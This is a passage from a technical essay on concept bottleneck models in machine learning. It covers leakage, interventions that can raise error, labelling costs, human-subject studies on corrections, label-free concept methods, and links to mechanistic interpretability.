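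The other evidence comes from the weights in f, which was linear in both models. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights. On average, the hybrid shared 4.31 of its five with the independent model, close to the 4.45 shared by two independent models that differed only in their random starting points. Without the full-intervention loss, the hybrid's overlap with the independent model fell to 2.01. So the loss leads f to give the named concepts much the same order of importance as a model with little leakage does.

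The overlap does not measure how much the unnamed units contribute. In an invented example, five concepts with weights of 3 could add at most 15 to a species' total, while 500 unnamed units with weights of 0.05 and values of 1 would add 25, even though none of them would appear in the top five. The accuracy figures suggest that the unnamed units matter a great deal, because the hybrid's lead of almost 26 points depends on information that the 22 concepts do not explain. A user who reads the concept scores cannot see what that information is. Shuffling the unnamed units' values between photographs and recording the loss of accuracy would test their contribution more directly.

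Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that with an incomplete concept set even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. The second point conflates explaining the model's prediction with determining the bird's actual species. In a model without leakage, yes-or-no concepts fully determine the output, even when they don't determine the species. Users of such a model get a complete explanation of its predictions, but those predictions are worse than the hybrid's, which are only partly explained.

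The defence also conflicts with the formal definition of interpretability that Espinosa Zarlenga helped to write. In January 2026, Barbiero and colleagues defined interpretable models as those that satisfy all four of their symmetries. For a concept-based model, this includes I(Y; X | C) = 0, which lets a user ignore the pixels. A model with benign leakage breaks this condition by design, because its output can differ between images that share the same concepts. The 2025 version of the theory by Barbiero and colleagues required only approximate equality between I(Y; X) and I(Y; C), but a 26-point difference in accuracy seems too large to count as approximate.

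Sufficiency partly solves this problem. It implies that I(Y; X | C, R) ≈ 0, so the image adds almost no information about Y once the user knows both the concepts and the residuals. But the January definition also requires that a user can translate the information into familiar terms and reason with it, and a user cannot do this with the residuals, which have no names. The June paper argues that it is unclear under which definition leakage makes a model less interpretable when concepts are incomplete, but the January definition appears to be one.

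### Correct interventions that do harm

Four months after the defence, Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote a paper on how it can fail. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) define the harm of an intervention as the resulting increase in the model's average task error. In Theorem 1, they state that this harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency is arbitrarily close to holding exactly.

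The proof constructs a small example in which the label is Y = C + bU, where C is a named concept, U is a property missing from the concept set, and b is a number greater than 1. C and U are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The encoder's prediction Ĉ is wrong with probability p. The residual Z is 1 if U differs from the predicted concept Ĉ and 0 if they match. The label predictor works out U from Z and the concept value it receives, then calculates Y.

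Suppose b is 10 and both C and U are 1, so the true answer is 11, but the encoder wrongly predicts that C is 0.

| | Concept value | Residual Z | U, as f works it out | Model's answer | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| After the correction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 |

Correcting the concept makes the decoding of U less accurate, because Z is still based on the old, mistaken prediction. If the encoder is wrong 10% of the time, correcting every mistake raises the average squared error from 0.1 to 10.

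Localisation holds exactly, because it compares only amounts of information. The true concept carries one bit about the answer. Given Z, the predicted concept also carries one bit, but f cannot recover U without this bit. The gap in sufficiency equals the entropy of the encoder's mistakes, about 0.47 bits when p is 0.1. Making mistakes rarer and b larger shrinks the gap without removing the harm. With p at 0.001 and b at 100, the gap is about 0.011 bits, and the corrections still add about 10 to the average squared error. The gap closes only when p is zero, when there are no mistakes to correct. The theorem therefore does not establish what happens under exact sufficiency, although the June definition requires only approximate sufficiency.

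The corrections make the model's wrong answers more extreme without changing how often it is wrong. This harm can be unlimited when measured by squared error or another error measure with no upper limit, but accuracy would not change.

The label predictor f in the proof is fitted to the encoder's predicted concepts, whereas the full-intervention loss would train it on corrected ones. Refitting f alone would not help much. When b is 10 and p is 0.1, even the best possible f for corrected concepts has an average squared error of 9. The encoder would also have to change so that Z stored U directly. The full-intervention loss encourages this, but only for the case where a person has corrected every concept.

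Real users will usually correct only a few concepts. Verghese and colleagues tested such partial corrections on CUB with 80 different sets of 50 concepts, using labels for individual photographs instead of whole species. Their hybrid CBMs had 32 unnamed units. For each model, a program corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With the full-intervention loss, the average error rose above its starting level at some point in 91.2% of these sequences. Corrections tended to do more harm when the concept set explained less of the task. The researchers suggest that a partial correction can produce a combination of concepts and residuals that did not occur in f's training.

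They then added a second penalty. During training, the procedure picks a random group of concepts to correct, then corrects one more and charges the model

max(0, error after the extra correction − error before it).

The penalty is zero if the extra correction helps or makes no difference. It adjusts f and the unnamed units but not the concept predictions, so training cannot reduce it by distorting those predictions. With both penalties, the share of sequences with a harmful state fell to 51.4%. Task accuracy before corrections barely changed, at 77.94% with neither penalty, 78.21% with the full-intervention loss and 78.11% with both. Concept predictions were slightly less accurate with both penalties than with neither.

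The percentages of harmful sequences overstate the problem, because a state counted as harmful if the average error rose by more than 0.00000001. With the full-intervention loss alone, the worst state found for each model raised the error by 0.0054 on average, equivalent to a fall of about 0.5% in the probability typically given to the right species. The second penalty cut this increase to 0.0004. These figures are averages over all the test photographs, and a correction could raise the error much more on a single photograph.

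The benefits were also small. With the full-intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts lowered the average error by only 0.0019, which raises the typical probability of the right species by about 0.2%. Corrections helped the hybrid considerably more in the June test. That test used species-wide concept labels, which partly reveal the species and may explain some of the difference. The experiments also used different image encoders, numbers of unnamed units and weights for the full-intervention loss, so we can't tell from them how much a hybrid CBM gains when the corrections describe only the bird in the photograph.

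## Human annotators, large models and mechanistic interpretability

Labels for individual photographs give a fairer test of a CBM than species-wide labels, but they take far more work. Describing each of CUB's 11,788 photographs with 112 concepts takes about 1.3 million yes-or-no judgements, while describing its 200 species takes 22,400. Medical images also need expert annotators. Skincon, a set of 3,886 photographs of skin conditions, covers 48 clinical concepts that two dermatologists selected. Furby's Cardiff University thesis, *Interpreting Concept Models For Effective Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), could use only 22 of them, because the other 26 each appeared in fewer than 50 images.

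Furby also tested how the cheaper kind of label affects a model, using pictures of playing cards in which each card was a concept. When the labels described each picture separately, hiding a card removed the model's prediction of that card and left its other predictions almost unchanged. When every type of poker hand had one fixed set of labels, most concept predictions stayed the same after a card was hidden, because the cards in a hand always appeared together and the model could infer one from another.

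### Uncertain and mistaken labels

When a branch hides a bird's belly, even a careful annotator can only give a probability for its colour, but most datasets record a yes or a no. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Weller, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when the person correcting a model is unsure. They built two datasets: UMNIST, which adds simulated uncertainty to handwritten digits, and CUB-S, for which people relabelled CUB with degrees of confidence. Existing models had weaknesses in handling uncertain corrections, and the results suggested that training on uncertain labels could reduce them.

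A CEM can at least represent such a correction. In the invented tanager example, setting "black wings" to 0.7 gives the mixture (1.4, 0.3), which adds 3.9 to the scarlet tanager's score. A definite yes would contribute 6 and a definite no −1. Whether 3.9 is the right amount depends on what the label predictor learned about intermediate values, and on whether the birdwatcher's 0.7 means the same as an annotator's.

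Other labels are wrong. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the training objective so that it depends less on the labels being correct. For each image, the procedure samples concept values from the model's predictions and trains the model to prefer the dataset's labels to that sample. This assumes only that the labels are better than the model's guesses, which is most plausible early in training.

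Penaloza and colleagues show that the resulting adjustment is the usual one multiplied by the model's confidence in the value it drew. Suppose a bird is wrongly labeled as having black wings. The mistaken label has half its usual effect if the model assigns "not black" a probability of 0.5, and nearly its full effect if that probability is 0.95. By this formula, the method offers the least protection when the model is most confident that the label is wrong.

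### When people make the corrections

Furby ran two experiments and described them as the first to study people and a CBM doing a task together. In the first, 12 dermatology clinicians each diagnosed ten skin images as melanoma or a harmless growth called seborrhoeic keratosis. They saw the model's diagnosis and its concepts, and could change any concept with a slider. Half also saw saliency maps.

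Seven of the clinicians used the sliders. They made 93 changes, 14 of which altered the model's diagnosis. Clinicians who made changes were right 78.6% of the time and those who made none were right 78.0% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some changes improved the accuracy of the concepts but not of the model's diagnoses. Furby infers that the clinicians were adjusting concepts that had little effect on the model's diagnoses.

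In the second, larger experiment, Furby recruited 104 people to play blackjack with advice from one of two models. The accurate model chose the right move 98.9% of the time. The other, which had learned from cards whose aces and sevens looked different, chose it 81.3% of the time. Some players saw only the suggested move, some also saw three concepts, such as the total of their cards, and some saw all the concepts and could change them. The table gives the players' own accuracy, in per cent, measured against a standard strategy guide.

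| What players saw | With the accurate model | With the inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Move and three concepts | 91.0 | 81.4 |
| All concepts, adjustable; player changed none | 86.6 | 75.7 |
| All concepts, adjustable; player changed some | 83.8 | 84.3 |
| As above with saliency maps; player changed none | 83.4 | 83.5 |
| As above with saliency maps; player changed some | 83.4 | 86.6 |

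Seeing three concepts improved players' accuracy (p = 0.042). This result is encouraging but fragile. The test was one-tailed, so it could detect only an improvement, and a two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.08. Furby also ran several such tests on groups averaging 13 people.

Only 23 of the 52 players who could change a concept did so. Changing concepts had no significant effect overall (p = 0.27). It seemed to help players with the inaccurate model, but they chose whether to make changes, so the more attentive players may account for the difference.

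These players behaved very differently from the programs that simulate corrections on CUB. Furby classed 160 of their 243 changes as exploration, such as moving a slider back and forth to see what the model would do. A benchmark that supplies only true values measures correction but not this exploration. With the accurate model, players' changes made both the concepts and the suggested moves worse, but with the inaccurate model, they made the concepts considerably more accurate, and the first few changes also tended to improve the moves.

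The experiments also measured trust by how often people agreed with the model. On images where clinicians changed a concept, they agreed with the model's first diagnosis 65.6% of the time, compared with 81.8% on the other images. The model was right 70% of the time, so Furby suggests that the sliders helped clinicians trust it about as much as its accuracy justified. Another explanation is that clinicians used the sliders when they already disagreed.

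Blackjack players who changed concepts agreed with the model's first suggestion about as often as those who didn't. Their agreement was higher, at 86.7% compared with 77.1%, when counting a match with any move the model suggested along the way, but this measure gives players who try several settings more chances to match.

Furby's review of earlier studies adds two practical limits. In a study by Barker and colleagues, 30 people chose the CUB concepts they thought relevant to identifying a bird, and a model using their choices did worse than one using concepts selected by a model. In another, by Ramaswamy and colleagues, 125 people preferred explanations with no more than 32 concepts, and became slower and less accurate at recognising concepts as the number grew. A CBM with all 112 CUB concepts has more than three times as many as they preferred.

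Furby argues that the findings also apply to CEMs and hybrid CBMs, because participants see only a model's outputs. This argument is reasonable for the benefit of seeing concepts but less convincing for corrections, since CEMs and IntCEMs respond to corrections differently from the plain CBMs in these experiments.

### Concepts without concept labels

Researchers have tried to avoid most of the labelling. One method, the post-hoc CBM, starts with a trained network and a few example images of each concept. For stripes, it finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates images with stripes from images without them. A new image's "stripes" score is how far the network's activity for that image lies in that direction.

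Label-free CBMs need no example images. As Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga describe the procedure, a program prompts a language model to list the most important features for recognising each class, then filters out concepts that are redundant, ambiguous or impossible to see. A model such as CLIP scores how well each remaining phrase fits a picture. CLIP gives many phrases similarly high scores, so the label-free CBM also learns a projection that separates them better.

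In January 2026, Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga judged label-free models to be "currently not as reliable as supervised concept-based models". They list how to intervene effectively on such models as an open question. Intervening is difficult partly because a similarity score has no natural value for "true". A designer can substitute a high value from the scores seen in training, but Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga report that such corrections work less well than setting a probability to 1.

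Espinosa Zarlenga adds that in their designers' own tests, label-free models still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks, so the generated concepts must be leaving something out. Label-free models also require a large model that is already competent in the subject, though this requirement will probably ease as large models improve. The concepts must be ones people can put into words, and that requirement will not ease, since a radiologist may recognise a pattern that has no name.

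A different approach looks for concepts inside a network before naming them. Its main tool is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the network's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In Discover-then-Name, a 2024 method that the tutorial highlights, a sparse autoencoder finds the features and a language model names them. Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga suggest that experts could name some of the features in specialised fields.

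Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, combine this idea with a small number of human labels. Suppose people have labelled photographs of kitchens only for "contains vegetables". The method, Concept Splitting, works as follows:

1. Train a CEM on the broad labels and collect its vectors for "contains vegetables".
2. Separate the vectors for images where the model predicts vegetables from the rest, and train a sparse autoencoder on each group.
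3. Treat each feature as a possible sub-concept, and label every image according to whether the feature is active.
4. Show an expert the images that activate the feature most strongly, so that the expert can name it "contains onions", for example.

The new labels then train a hierarchical CEM (HiCEM), which predicts the broad concept from the narrower ones. If p⁺ is the highest probability among sub-concepts that occur only with vegetables, and p⁻ the highest among those that occur only without them, the probability of vegetables is

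p = ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻).

With onions at 0.9, carrots at 0.2 and a p⁻ of 0.3, the result is 0.8.

Concept Splitting depends on leakage, meaning that a concept's vectors hold more information than its label. The vectors for "contains vegetables" can reveal onions only because of this extra information. Concept Splitting gives the information a name, which lets a person correct it.

Hill and colleagues report, with support from a user study, that the method found sub-concepts people could interpret. They also report that HiCEMs were competitive in task accuracy. Corrections to both broad and narrow concepts improved the models' answers. One test set, PseudoKitchens, consists of computer-generated images of kitchens, so the researchers knew exactly what each image contained and could check the discovered concepts against those contents.

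The formula assumes that the sub-concepts cover every kind of vegetable. If the sparse autoencoder found no feature for leeks, a kitchen whose only vegetables were leeks might score 0.1 on every vegetable sub-concept. With a p⁻ of 0.1, "contains vegetables" would then score 0.5, unless training had stretched another sub-concept to include leeks, in which case that sub-concept would no longer match its name.

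### Concepts in language models

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga say that researchers have yet to integrate concept-based models properly with large models, and they ask whether a concept in a text should describe a token (a word or part of a word), a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. The choice affects how many corrections a person has to make. "Sarcastic" usually describes at least a sentence, so a person could correct it once if the model stored it for a whole product review, but might need to make dozens of consistent corrections if the model stored it separately for each token.

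They also ask what counts as a concept in text, genomics, finance or law. Two people looking at the same photograph will usually agree on a visual concept such as "black wings". But lawyers argue about a concept such as "reasonable" in a contract, so a label for it would record one side's opinion.

The tutorial cites two attempts to build concepts into language models: *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, which Sun and colleagues presented in 2025, and an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. The Guide Labs model suggests that size alone is not the obstacle. But a parameter count does not measure how much of a model's output depends on its named concepts, and securing that dependence is the harder problem for a system that must write about anything.

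No list of concepts could be complete for such a system. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore thinks the case for benign leakage is strongest here, and that insisting on removing leakage could make concept-based models unappealing before anyone has explored their potential. The drawback, as with the CUB hybrid, is that the named concepts would only partly explain the predictions. Removing the unnamed part of a language model and measuring how much worse its predictions become would show how much the model depends on that part.

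### Building concepts in or finding them afterwards

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what an already trained network computes by studying its internal parts. The designer of a CBM, by contrast, must choose at least some concepts in advance. However, a CBM's concepts have names from the start, and its design specifies where to make corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks mechanistic interpretability and CBM research share a goal. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders look for features that each respond to one concept, and the June 2026 paper presents localisation, one of the two conditions for benign leakage, as a formal version of that aim. On this view, steering a language model by changing one such feature is a use of benign leakage. Mechanistic researchers accept leakage as unavoidable and try to localise concepts despite it, while most CBM researchers try to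 eliminate it. Espinosa Zarlenga wants CBM researchers to learn from the mechanistic approach.

The comparison is useful but inexact. Checking localisation means comparing a representation with a concept's true value, which a labelled dataset supplies. Features from a sparse autoencoder come without true values, so someone has to decide what a feature means before anyone can check its localisation.

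Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain why that decision is difficult. A sparse autoencoder turns a network's activity a into features φ(a), then uses a second function ψ to rebuild the activity from them. Training minimises

‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖² + λ‖φ(a)‖₁.

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activity, and the second penalises features for being active. Very different sets of features can have similar totals. For example, one set might have separate features for speech and music while another blends them. A researcher cannot tell from a low total which set, if either, matches the concepts they are looking for.

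Automatic descriptions are not conclusive. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues in which such descriptions scored well even on random structure, a problem similar to the one Adebayo and colleagues found with some saliency maps. Joshi and colleagues also cite evidence that classifiers built on sparse-autoencoder features fail when the data change. They see these results as reasons to improve the training and testing of sparse autoencoders, not to abandon them.

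Their remedy is to collect data in which the concepts vary separately. If sentiment and topic always change together in the training texts, a method cannot tell them apart without further assumptions. CBMs face the same limit despite their concept labels, for example with Furby's fixed poker hands and CUB's species-wide labels.

Joshi and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of claim, each needing stronger evidence than the one before: that a concept is associated with a behaviour, that changing the concept changes the behaviour, and that changing it would have altered the outcome in a particular case. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on models' internals, they judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported.

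In CBMs, concept accuracy supports only the first kind of claim, while interventions support the second. The ability to intervene is an advantage of CBMs, but average gains on a benchmark do not guarantee that a correction will help with a given X-ray.

The same paper criticises the symmetries that Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use to define interpretability. It argues that the theory doesn't explain how breaking a symmetry leads to a particular failure in an existing method. It also argues that favouring human concepts risks a "streetlight effect", in which researchers search where it is easiest to look and miss structure that affects the model's behaviour but has no human name.

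Espinosa Zarlenga's own work supports the second complaint. The tutorial includes a diagram, based on research into the chess program AlphaZero, in which human and machine representations only partly overlap. The unnamed units in the CUB hybrid are an example. The symmetries can still define what it would take for a person to follow a model, but they are a poor guide to everything the model has learned, which an auditor looking for an unexpected shortcut also needs to know.

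A model no longer needs built-in concepts to be correctable. In 2024, Sonia Laguna and colleagues showed how to make an ordinary trained network respond to concept corrections, using only a small set of concept labels. They train a probe to read concepts from the network's internal activity. When a person corrects a concept, the method changes that activity just enough for the probe to return the new value, and the network finishes its computation from there. Espinosa Zarlenga's ordinary network also became correctable, through the full-intervention loss, although its training used concept labels throughout.

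These results weaken the argument for a bottleneck when the only aim is to let experts correct a model, but they do less to weaken the argument that a bottleneck helps explain predictions. A probe shows that someone can read "bone spurs" from a network's activity, and a successful correction shows that changing this activity changes the answer. Neither shows that the network relied on bone spurs for its original prediction. In a scalar CBM with a linear label predictor, anyone can calculate how much the "bone spurs" score contributed, although leakage may make the score reflect more than bone spurs.
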